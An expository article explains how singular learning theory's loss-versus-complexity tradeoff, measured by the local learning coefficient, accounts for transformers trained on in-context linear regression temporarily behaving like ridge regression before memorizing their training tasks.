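# Singular learning theory and the transient ridge solution in in-context regression transformers

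## The regression task, its two ideal solutions and the puzzle

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics about models in which many different parameter settings produce the same function. Neural networks are such models, and researchers have recently used the theory to study how they change during training. In one small, artificial test case, researchers train a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, to solve linear regression problems from a fixed collection. When the collection is of intermediate size, the network first behaves like ridge regression, a textbook method that works on any linear problem, and later shifts to a method that works well only on the problems in the collection. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) named this temporary behavior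 "transient ridge" and explained it by a tradeoff between loss and complexity that changes over training.

### Training and in-context learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and, at each position, outputs a prediction based on everything up to that position. Training starts from random parameters and proceeds by gradient descent. Each step computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the network's predictions are on a batch of sequences, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In regression, the loss is usually the squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer.

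A trained transformer can pick up a new task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a prompt that pairs a few French words with their English translations and ends with "chien", to which the model responds "dog". It is hard to tell whether the examples taught a language model anything or only pointed to something already in its training text, because nobody can list the tasks that the text contains.

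Garg and colleagues therefore studied the question in a setting they fully controlled. They trained transformers from scratch on inputs and outputs of random linear functions in 20 dimensions. The networks predicted the outputs of unseen functions about as well as least squares, the optimal method for that noise-free problem. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) compared trained transformers with several standard estimators and found a close match, and larger networks converged on the Bayesian estimators.

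In most of this early work, every training sequence used a new function. Garg and colleagues also tried limiting training to 10,000 weight vectors. The network's error on new functions was still below 0.001, while even the best-fitting of the 10,000 vectors would have given an error of about 0.5. So a finite set of tasks could be enough for a network to learn a general method, which raised the question of how small that set can be.

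### The task and its two best predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made the number of pretraining tasks their main variable. Most later work on transient ridge has kept their set-up, with small changes.

Before training begins, the experimenter draws M vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution in D dimensions (the bell curve, centred on zero, with variance one in every direction). Each vector $\mathbf{t}$ is a task, and M is the task diversity. To make a training sequence, the experimenter picks one of the M tasks at random, draws K inputs $x_1, \dots, x_K$ from a standard Gaussian, and computes a label for each:

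$$y_k = \mathbf{t}^\top x_k + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Each sequence has newly sampled inputs and noise, so the network practically never receives the same sequence twice, and only the tasks recur. At position k, the transformer has k−1 complete examples and the new input $x_k$, and has to predict $y_k$. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all K positions. In the standard experiment, D is 8, K is 16 and the noise variance σ² is 0.25.

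The experimenter can then measure the network's loss on the training distribution, using new sequences from the same M tasks, and its loss on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian.

Linear regression is convenient here because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, statisticians already know the right answers, which come from Bayesian inference. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible tasks before any data arrive. Each example shifts probability toward the tasks that better predict its label, and the updated distribution is the posterior. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The best predictor therefore depends on the prior, and this set-up has two candidate priors.

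If the prior puts equal weight on each of the M training tasks and none elsewhere, the posterior average is

$$\hat{\mathbf{t}}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{p_1 \mathbf{t}_1 + \dots + p_M \mathbf{t}_M}{p_1 + \dots + p_M}, \qquad p_m = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert Y - X\mathbf{t}_m\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here the rows of X are the k−1 labeled inputs and Y holds their labels, so the double bars give the sum of task m's squared errors on the context. Each training task gets a weight $p_m$ that shrinks quickly as this sum grows. The prediction for $x_k$ is $\hat{\mathbf{t}}_{\text{mem}}^\top x_k$. This memorizing predictor is known as dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. A network can compute it only if its parameters somehow store all M tasks.

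If the prior is instead the Gaussian from which the tasks originally came, the posterior density of a task $\mathbf{t}$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Y - X\mathbf{t}\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{t}\rVert^2\Big),$$

with X and Y as before. This density is itself Gaussian, so its average sits at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{t}}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

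That is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The penalty coefficient equals the noise variance. With an empty context, the estimate is zero. The formula does not depend on the M training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

For any predictor, the expected loss equals the loss of the best predictor plus the average squared distance between their predictions. On the training distribution, the best predictor is the memorizing one for every finite M. A network that behaves like ridge therefore has a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor, and the difference is exactly the average squared distance between their predictions.

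### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose there are only two training tasks, +1 and −1, in one dimension, with noise variance 0.25. The context contains a single pair, x = 1 and y = 0.5.

Task +1 predicts a label of 1, an error of 0.5, so its weight is exp(−0.25/0.5), or about 0.607. Task −1 has an error of 1.5, so its weight is exp(−2.25/0.5), or about 0.011. The memorizing estimate is (0.607 − 0.011)/(0.607 + 0.011), or about 0.96. The ridge estimate is 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

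If the true task is 0.5, ridge's estimate is off by 0.10 and the memorizing predictor's by 0.46, so their squared errors are 0.01 and about 0.21. In training, however, the task is always +1 or −1, and given this context it is +1 with probability 0.98. Averaged over those two possibilities, the memorizing predictor's squared error is about 0.07 and ridge's is about 0.39.

More examples do not help the memorizing predictor on the new task. With ten copies of the same pair in the context, ridge gives an estimate of 0.49, while the memorizing estimate is 1.00 to many decimal places. The extra examples only increase the probability that the memorizing predictor assigns to +1, the better of its two options.

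The gap narrows as M grows. The M training tasks are a random sample from the Gaussian, so a weighted average over them approximates the corresponding average over the whole Gaussian. Carroll and colleagues note that for any fixed context the memorizing estimate converges to the ridge estimate as M goes to infinity. For example, with an empty context, ridge gives zero and the memorizing predictor gives the mean of the M tasks, whose expected squared length is D/M. In eight dimensions, this is 1 for eight tasks and less than 0.01 for a thousand. Once the context contains examples, the approximation needs many more tasks, because only those that fit the examples still carry any weight.

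How much the two predictors differ also depends on context length. On sequences from a training task, a long context nearly determines the task, so both estimates are close to it despite their different priors. With a short context, the estimates depend more on the priors. The predictors therefore differ most at early positions, especially when the context holds fewer examples than the task has dimensions.

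### What the 2023 experiments found

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps at each of many values of M and compared its predictions with both formulas. Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor, close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved away from that predictor's and towards ridge. Part of this is expected because the two predictors converge, but the transformer approached ridge at much smaller M than the memorizing predictor did. It was much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor, which is optimal for the training objective, and somewhat worse on the training tasks. Their title calls the result "non-Bayesian" because the behaviour departs from the Bayesian answer for the training distribution, although it matches the Bayesian answer for the Gaussian.

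They then trained the network on more sequences while keeping M the same. Below a certain M, the extra data pushed the network towards memorizing the tasks. Above a point between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), it brought the network closer to ridge instead, even though one would expect more practice on the same tasks to encourage memorization. This turning point is the task diversity threshold, and it was in the same place whether they doubled the batch size or the number of steps. A smaller network with four layers had a lower threshold, about 2<sup>11.5</sup> or 2,900 tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy somewhat. When the dimension of the tasks rose from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose only from about 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>15</sup> to 2<sup>16</sup>, even though the space of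 possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

To test whether the networks above the threshold had just not trained for long enough, Raventós and colleagues ran the smaller network for two million steps, four times the usual length. The threshold stayed where it was. They also recorded the step at which each run came closest to ridge. Up to about 1,000 tasks, this step grew roughly as M to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks about doubled it. Beyond that, the pattern no longer held, and the distance to ridge was still shrinking when training stopped. This suggests that too little training does not explain the threshold, but, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, a finite run with a decaying learning rate cannot show what unlimited training would do.

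Below the threshold, their learning curves already showed the detour, with the distance to ridge first falling and then rising as the network moved towards the memorizing predictor. They treated this mainly as evidence about the threshold. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, reported it as a separate finding and called it "forgetting". They repeated the experiment with a network of the same size and tracked the loss on new tasks throughout training, for values of M from 2 to about a million.

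| Training tasks (M) | Loss on new tasks during training | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never improves on its starting value | Memorizing predictor |
| 16 to 64 | Falls part of the way, then rises | Memorizing predictor |
| 128 to 2,048 | Falls to the level of ridge, then rises | Between the two |
| 4,096 and above | Falls to the level of ridge and stays there | Ridge predictor |

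The results are most striking for 128 to 2,048 training tasks, where the network at its best point in training did as well on new tasks as on its training tasks. For 256 tasks, Panwar and colleagues show that it matched ridge at every context length at that point and then moved away. (The evidence for 16 to 64 tasks is less clear, because the main text describes this group as free of forgetting while the appendix reports a dip and a rise.) The effect persisted across changes in model size, learning rate and learning-rate schedule. It was larger for tasks of higher dimension and, at 256 tasks and above, for bigger networks, so it is hard to explain by the network being too small.

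The two sets of results differ on where the upper boundary lies. Panwar and colleagues count a run as stable if it still matches ridge after 500,000 steps, and by that test runs are stable from 4,096 tasks. Raventós and colleagues looked at which way more data moved the network, and found that it moved away from ridge at up to 16,384 tasks. So some of the runs in the last row of the table would probably also have drifted from ridge with more data.

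The pattern also appears outside regression. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that transformers trained to classify images first took the labels from the examples in the context and later relied on memorized labels, while the training loss kept falling. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced both the effect of task diversity and the later loss of generalization in regression, in a classification task and in a task about drawing balls from urns. The same division between few and many tasks appears in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), where the test loss rises during training with few tasks and falls steadily with many.

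### The puzzle

Two things need explaining: why a network starts to behave like ridge during training, even though the memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training data, and why it later stops. Singh and colleagues raised both questions for classification. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, still describe the first as something of a paradox, because a learner that fully optimizes the training objective treats every context as coming from one of the training tasks and should be useless on any other.

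A lack of capacity to store M tasks may be part of the answer to the first question, but it does not explain why the network ends up at ridge in particular. A network could fall short of the memorizing predictor in many ways, and Wurgaft and colleagues ask why it should arrive at the one that matches the process behind the tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested a simple version of the capacity idea, in which the network remembers the training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each stored task in the memorizing predictor with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width of the clouds to give the best results on new tasks. At intermediate M the transformer still outperformed this smoothed predictor, so imprecise memory of the training tasks is not enough to account for what the network does.

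The difference in accuracy answers the second question. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss at every finite M, so a procedure that keeps lowering the loss should tend to move towards it eventually. But the same reasoning applies from the first training step, so it doesn't explain why the model approaches ridge first.

Panwar and colleagues speculate that a smooth Gaussian over tasks is easier to learn than a long list of separate points, except when the list is very short. That exception would also fit the absence of any detour through ridge at two to eight tasks. Simplicity is a plausible reason for ridge to come first, but it doesn't explain why the network later leaves ridge, which is just as simple at the end of training as in the middle.

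Carroll and colleagues concluded that both considerations must matter and that the balance between them must shift during training. They looked to singular learning theory for a rule describing how it shifts.

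## How Bayesian free energy weighs loss against complexity

The rule that Carroll and colleagues adopted comes from Bayesian inference about the transformer's whole parameter setting $w$. In singular learning theory, the prior $\varphi$ covers all such settings, and the data are the training sequences. The ridge and memorizing predictors also use Bayesian inference, but they infer the task behind a single context.

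After $n$ sequences, the posterior probability of a region of parameter space depends on how well its best parameters fit the data and on how many of their neighbours fit almost as well. A large region of fairly good parameters can have more probability than a tiny region of excellent ones. Carroll and colleagues compare a region around parameters that implement ridge with a region around parameters that implement the memorizing predictor. The number of parameters, the usual statistical measure of complexity, is the same for both regions because they belong to the same network.

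### Singular models

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) calls a statistical model regular if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in each direction of parameter space, so the second condition means that every direction has some effect. A model that fails either condition is singular.

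The problem appears even in a network with two parameters, which multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$ to output $abx$. The settings $(a, b) = (1, 6)$, $(2, 3)$ and $(3, 2)$ all give the same function, $6x$. If the correct slope is 6 and the inputs have variance one, the expected squared error exceeds its minimum by $(ab-6)^2$, which is zero along the curve $ab=6$. If the correct slope is 0, the excess is $a^2b^2$, which is zero along both axes.

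Transformers contain many such products of weights. Weights can also vary freely when one weight matrix has a column of zeros, because the entries in the matching row of the preceding matrix then have no effect on the output (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Classical large-sample statistics assumes that the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. In a singular model, the set of minima can be a curve, a surface or several of these crossing one another. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such cases, using tools from algebraic geometry.

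### The local learning coefficient

Take a local minimum $w^*$ of the expected loss, and a small ball around it in which no parameter setting does better. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, put the idea as a question: how many parameters are almost as good as the best one? The volume shrinks as the tolerance does, and for small $\epsilon$ it follows the law

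$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of $w^*$. The constant $c$ is positive, and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases.

With a single parameter and the loss $w^2$, the parameter values whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form an interval from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its length is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so the LLC is 1/4. At a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second has length 0.2. If the tolerance falls by a factor of 16, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 4 and the second by only a factor of 2. A lower LLC means that the set of low-loss parameters shrinks more slowly as the tolerance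 falls.

In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form an ellipsoid. Each of its $d$ axes has length proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$ and the LLC is $d/2$ at every minimum. In a singular model, the LLC can be lower than $d/2$ and can differ between minima. Comparing ridge with the memorizing predictor requires this variation between minima.

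In the two-parameter network, when the correct slope is 6, only movement across the curve $ab=6$ raises the loss, so the LLC is 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular two-parameter model. When the correct slope is 0, the LLC at the crossing of the axes is also 1/2, but Levine shows that the area gains a logarithmic factor, so the multiplicity is 2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives the LLC for a larger example, a two-layer network whose hidden neurons square their inputs. In typical cases, a neuron with 20 incoming and 10 outgoing weights adds 29/2 to the LLC instead of 30/2. One direction does not contribute because scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down to compensate leaves the network's output unchanged.

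When the multiplicity is 1, halving a small tolerance shrinks the set of good parameters by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, so the LLC, $\lambda$, is also the number of extra bits needed to specify that set. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the parameters' coordinates, whereas measures based on the curvature of the loss generally do not.

A solution's complexity, as measured by the LLC, depends on the model that implements it. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that outputs $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=0$, where the model computes the lookup table, the squared error grows like $w^{16}$, so the LLC is 1/16. At $w=1$, where it computes the identity function, the LLC is 1/2. The lookup table has the lower LLC even though it is much harder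 to describe. Similarly, ridge regression's short formula does not guarantee a low LLC in a transformer. Researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling nearby parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues use a different measure of complexity, based on compression.

### From volume to free energy

Let $\ell_n(w)$ be the average negative log likelihood of $n$ samples, that is, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model with parameters $w$ assigns to each sample, averaged over the samples. The posterior weight of a region $U$, before normalization, and its free energy are

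$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw, \qquad F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U).$$

A rough calculation shows where the LLC enters. Let $u$ be the best parameter setting in the region. A setting whose loss is higher by $\delta$ has its weight reduced by a factor of $e^{-n\delta}$. This factor is close to 1 when $\delta$ is well below $1/n$ and negligible when $\delta$ is well above it. The integral is therefore about $e^{-n\ell_n(u)}$ times the volume of settings within $1/n$ of the best loss. With multiplicity 1, that volume is about $c\,n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of the product is

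$$n\ell_n(u) + \lambda \log n - \log c.$$

The integral can be computed exactly for the two one-parameter losses. With 10,000 samples, a flat prior and a minimum loss of zero, it is about 0.018 for $w^2$ and 0.18 for $w^4$. Both minima fit perfectly, but the quartic one has about ten times the posterior weight.

Watanabe's free energy formula makes this precise. As $n$ grows,

$$F_n(U) = n\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

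where the last term stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only in proportion to its logarithm.

The formula needs several conditions, which Lau and colleagues collect:

- The samples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The log likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near each point, and the parameter space is bounded.
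- The prior is positive at $u$.
- The setting $u$ minimizes the expected loss within the region, and no equally good setting there has a lower LLC.
- The log likelihood ratio between $u$ and other settings has "relatively finite variance": the mean of its square is at most a fixed multiple of its mean. All the best settings in the region must also give the same distribution.

The variance condition holds automatically when the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Ridge does not reproduce the training distribution for any finite M, so the condition is an additional assumption for ridge.

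### When the balance tips

Let $u$ be the ridge solution, with region $U$, and $v$ the memorizing solution, with region $V$. The logarithm of the ratio of their posterior probabilities, the log-odds, is the difference between their free energies. If the lower-order terms cancel, it is

$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} = F_n(V) - F_n(U) \approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n - \Delta\ell\; n.$$

Here $\Delta\ell = \ell_n(u)-\ell_n(v)$ is the loss gap, the amount by which ridge has the higher loss, and $\Delta\lambda=\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)$ is the LLC gap, the amount by which the memorizing solution is more complex. When both gaps are positive, the two terms pull in opposite directions, and they are equal when

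$$\frac{\log n}{n} = \frac{\Delta\ell}{\Delta\lambda}.$$

For $n$ above 3, the left side decreases as $n$ grows, so the posterior favours ridge up to the crossover and the memorizing solution afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call the principle behind this shift internal model selection, because the selection is between solutions inside one model.

Suppose the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 20. Their ratio is 0.0005, which puts the crossover near 19,800 samples. The log-odds in favour of ridge rise to a peak of about 132 at 2,000 samples, because the logarithmic term grows faster than the linear term while $n$ is small. After that, the linear term grows faster and the log-odds fall. At 19,000 samples the odds are about 1,100 to 1 for ridge, and at 20,500 they are about 600 to 1 against it. The switch is abrupt even though both terms change smoothly, because odds are exponentials of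 differences in free energy.

If the loss gap is instead 0.001 and the LLC gap is 40, the ratio of the loss gap to the LLC gap is twenty times smaller, and the crossover moves to about 527,000 samples, nearly 27 times as many. A smaller loss gap and a larger LLC gap both delay the switch.

The formula describes the limit of large $n$, but a crossover happens at finite $n$, so its accuracy there needs testing. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) tested it on a network small enough to sample the whole posterior. The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them, and its solutions look like regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5, because its extra corner fixes three more parameters. With a constant added for the prior's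 effect on each solution, the formula predicts a crossover at 601 samples. In the sampled posterior, the change from pentagon to hexagon came between 600 and 700.

This is good support for the formula, but without the constants, the same two gaps would put the crossover at about 445 samples. Chen and colleagues estimated the constants from the size of each solution's weights, since their prior gave less probability to large weights. They warn that the formula may not describe the posterior well below about 400 samples.

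### From squared error to log likelihood

The free energy formula uses negative log likelihood, whereas the transformers train on squared error. To convert one into the other, suppose that each label has a Gaussian distribution around the transformer's prediction, with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ as the data. The negative log likelihood of one label is then its squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. One sample is a whole sequence with K labels, and the training loss is the average of their squared errors, so

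$$\text{negative log likelihood per sequence} = \frac{K}{2\sigma^2}\times\text{mean squared error} + \text{constant}.$$

Carroll and colleagues used sequences of 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.125, half the variance used by Raventós and colleagues, so the factor is $16/0.25 = 64$. The constant is the same for every solution, so it cancels in the loss gap.

The conversion greatly changes the crossover point. The log-likelihood gap of 0.01 in the first example above is a squared-error gap of about 0.00016. If the squared-error gap were 0.01 instead, the log-likelihood gap would be 0.64, and with an LLC gap of 20 the crossover would come at about 158 sequences rather than 19,800. The theoretical LLC is the same in either unit, because multiplying the loss by 64 rescales the tolerance but does not change the exponent.

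### What the tradeoff predicts for transient ridge

Carroll and colleagues use the log-odds formula as a qualitative guide to training. Their explanation depends on how the two gaps change with the number of training tasks.

The loss gap shrinks as the number of tasks M grows, since the memorizing predictor converges to ridge. The first position in a sequence, where the context is empty, sets a minimum for the gap. The squared distance between the two predictions there averages 8/M in eight dimensions. After averaging over 16 positions and multiplying by 64, this position alone contributes 32/M to the log-likelihood gap, which is 0.5 for 64 tasks and about 0.03 for 1,024.

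The LLC gap should grow with M because a network that stores more tasks has to hold more of its parameters at particular values. The ridge formula contains none of the training tasks, so its complexity should depend little on their number. When M is very small, memorizing is probably simpler than ridge as well as more accurate. With a single task, for example, the network can ignore the context and always apply the same regression vector.

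Together these trends give three regimes:

| Task diversity (M) | Loss of memorizing solution, compared with ridge | LLC of memorizing solution, compared with ridge | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower | Much lower | Straight to the memorizing predictor |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | Towards ridge, then to the memorizing predictor |
| High | Slightly lower | Much higher | To ridge, with no departure before training ends |

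In the intermediate regime, the switch should come later as M rises, because both trends delay the crossover. Between the regimes, the posterior favours one solution less strongly, so Carroll and colleagues expect gradual changes in behaviour instead of sharp boundaries. In the high regime, the memorizing solution still has the lower loss and the formula gives a crossover at some finite $n$, but ordinary training should stop well short of it.

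The ridge solution comes first because it is simpler and the complexity term matters most while $n$ is small. A more complex solution with lower loss later replaces it because the loss term grows faster with $n$ than the complexity term. This can happen even if ridge's own loss and complexity stay the same.

This account explains something only if the complexities are measured separately. Otherwise, anyone could call ridge "simpler" because it appears first, then use its simplicity to explain why it appears first. Lau and colleagues accept a similar objection from a critic of singular learning theory, who argues that the LLC describes what a given model is biased towards, so a bias towards low LLC cannot by itself explain why neural networks favour functions that people find simple. For transient ridge, the testable claim is that the memorizing solution's LLC rises with the number of tasks,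 M, and overtakes ridge's at about the value of M where the detour first appears.

### What the explanation assumes

The derivation above assumed that the lower-order terms cancel. When the crossover comes at a large $n$, a moderate difference in these constants has little effect. In the example with a crossover near 19,800, adding 10 to the memorizing solution's free energy would delay the switch by only about 1,100 samples. But the constants may be far larger in a transformer. Under the Gaussian prior that Chen and colleagues used, the main contribution is half the sum of the squared parameters, and Carroll and colleagues' network has 2.65 million parameters. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these terms could influence the outcome, especially at low $n$, and that theorists understand them less well than the LLC.

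Ridge may not be a local minimum of the training loss, which is a second assumption. Excess training loss is a squared distance from the memorizing predictor, so predictions a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from ridge to that predictor have $(1-\alpha)^2$ times the excess loss of ridge, which falls as soon as $\alpha$ rises above zero. If a small change in the transformer's parameters can shift its predictions slightly in this direction, ridge is not a minimum. It may then be a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. As Levine points out, the usual definition of the LLC breaks down at a saddle, because the volume of parameter settings below the tolerance no longer shrinks to zero as the tolerance does.

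Chen and Murfet (2025) partly address this problem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They break a distribution over sequences into patterns of decreasing size and prove, under some assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to the smallest ones. The estimates therefore reflect a coarser version of the data, and a parameter setting can be a minimum for that version without being one for the real data. When M is large, the difference between M separate tasks and a smooth Gaussian may be too fine to affect the estimates. However, the theory covers sequences of discrete symbols, so extending it to regression is conjecture. It also does more to justify the LLC estimates than to justify using the free energy formula around ridge.

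Finally, the explanation treats training steps as samples. Each step uses 1,024 new sequences, so the amount of data grows with training, which makes the analogy closer than it would be for a network that repeatedly trains on a fixed dataset. But the training sequences cannot be counted literally as samples. For 64 tasks, the loss gap is at least about 0.5, so with an LLC gap of 20 the posterior would switch after at most 215 sequences, about a fifth of the first batch. In Carroll and colleagues' run with 64 tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest at step 9,200, after 9.4 million sequences. A crossover at that point would need an LLC gap of at least 290,000, which is more than a fifth of the LLC's largest possible value in this network, $d/2$.

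Carroll and colleagues take only the direction of the tradeoff and the order of events from the formula, and do not claim such a numerical match. They suppose that gradient training follows some similar rule that nobody has yet identified. Whether training resembles Bayesian updating closely enough to justify this is a separate question.

### Moves towards a simpler solution

Grokking happens in the reverse order. A network first memorizes its training examples, reaching near-zero training loss but performing poorly on new examples, and much later abruptly starts to generalize. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a move to a simpler solution of equal loss, and note that their tradeoff does not explain it.

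If the two solutions have the same loss, the term proportional to $n$ in the log-odds formula vanishes and only the LLC gap times $\log n$ remains. This favours the simpler solution for every $n$ above 1, by a margin that grows with $n$. The complex solution never leads, so the posterior never switches from it to the simpler one. More generally, Chen and colleagues show that when the constants are equal, a switch that lowers the loss must raise the LLC.

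Unequal constants can change this. Suppose the generalizing solution has an LLC lower by 5 but a constant term higher by 40, perhaps because it needs larger weights, which the prior makes unlikely. The memorizing solution then has the lower free energy while $5\log n < 40$, or up to about 3,000 samples, and the generalizing solution has the lower free energy after that. The switching point depends heavily on the constants, since a difference of 50 would move it to about 22,000 samples. The multiplicity term could also contribute, but $\log\log n$ increases only from 1.9 to 2.6 between a thousand and a million samples.

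Even this version requires $n to grow, but the dataset usually stays fixed in grokking experiments. Cullen and colleagues therefore don't equate sample size with training time. In their account, the LLC determines which of two solutions with similar loss the posterior favours, while the optimization dynamics determine when the network moves between them. The posterior may favour the simpler solution throughout, even if training takes a long time to reach it. A similarly slow transition could also keep a transformer near ridge after the posterior had shifted to the memorizing solution.

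## How transformers move towards ridge and away again

To test the predicted order of events, researchers need training runs that differ only in the number of tasks, M, and a record of how the network behaves at each stage. Panwar and colleagues had mainly followed the loss curves. Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller network and more values of M, and also compared the runs' predictions on sequences from a training task.

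### The experiment

Their main transformer has 2.65 million parameters in two layers, each with four attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions. It is shallower than the eight-layer network of Raventós and colleagues but wider, representing each position with 512 numbers instead of 128. The tasks again have 8 dimensions and each sequence contains 16 examples.

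Carroll and colleagues trained this network 24 times, starting from the same random parameters each time. In 23 runs, the number of training tasks, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768. In the last, which they label M = ∞, every sequence had a new task from the Gaussian. For the finite runs, they drew one long list of tasks and gave each run the first M, so each task set contained all the smaller ones. The first task on the list, the root task, is in every finite set, so sequences from it can be used to compare how these runs behave on training data.

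Each run lasted 150,000 steps with 1,024 new sequences per step, for a total of 153.6 million sequences, compared with 128 million in the earlier study. The learning rate, which scales the size of each step, rose linearly from 0 to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. Training used no weight decay. Carroll and colleagues saved 2,203 checkpoints (copies of the parameters) from each run, one every 100 steps and the rest concentrated early in training, when the network changes fastest.

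This design removes most differences between runs other than M. However, all the runs share one random seed, one starting point and one list of tasks, so they don't show how much the results would vary by chance.

### Joint trajectory principal component analysis

The loss on new tasks is a single number per checkpoint. When it rises, the network may be moving towards the memorizing predictor or just getting worse in some other way. Carroll and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most, to see where the network was going. Their version, joint trajectory PCA, has four steps:

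1. Take 512 sequences from the root task and record a checkpoint's prediction at all 16 positions of each. The result is a row of 8,192 numbers that describes the network's behaviour without reference to its parameters.
2. Do the same for every checkpoint of every run, and stack the rows into one matrix $F$. With 24 runs and 2,203 checkpoints, it has 52,872 rows.
3. Subtract the mean of each column and compute the singular value decomposition $F = U\Lambda V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of predictions, ordered by how much of the variance they explain.
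4. Keep only the first two columns, $V_2$, and multiply each row by them. A checkpoint with predictions $f_M(t)$ becomes the point $f_M(t)V_2$ in a plane, and each run becomes a curve.

All the runs share the same two axes, so their curves can be compared. Carroll and colleagues also plotted the ridge predictor and the memorizing predictor for each M in this plane. They left these ideal predictors out of the matrix, so the predictors did not affect the axes.

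The first axis closely follows the loss on the root task and roughly measures how far training has progressed. The second lines up with the difference between ridge and the memorizing predictors. Nearly half the runs end close to ridge and half end close to a memorizing predictor, so this difference was bound to account for much of the variation. The paths of the runs that end at a memorizing predictor are more informative than this alignment, because nothing in the method forces them to pass near ridge.

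The two axes explain only 27.5% of the variance, so points that are close together in the plane may be far apart in the full space. As a check, Carroll and colleagues also measured the distances from each network's predictions to both ideal predictors without the projection. The logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone give nearly the same curves as the full set, but the evenly spaced ones alone give quite different curves, because far fewer of them come from early training. The number of sequences matters less, and the curves are fairly stable from 16 sequences upwards.

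The method does not depend on regression. *Structural Inference* (2025) adapts it to a small language model and plots a separate curve for each dataset to show how the attention heads' responses develop during training.

### What happens at each number of tasks

With one to four training tasks, the network goes straight to the memorizing predictor. Its loss on new tasks is lowest within the first 40 steps, before it has learned much. With a single training task, this happens because learning that task makes the network worse on others. A network that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of about 8 on new tasks, ignoring noise. One that always applies its training task has an error of about 16, because its predictions are unrelated to the correct answers and typically as large, which adds about another 8.

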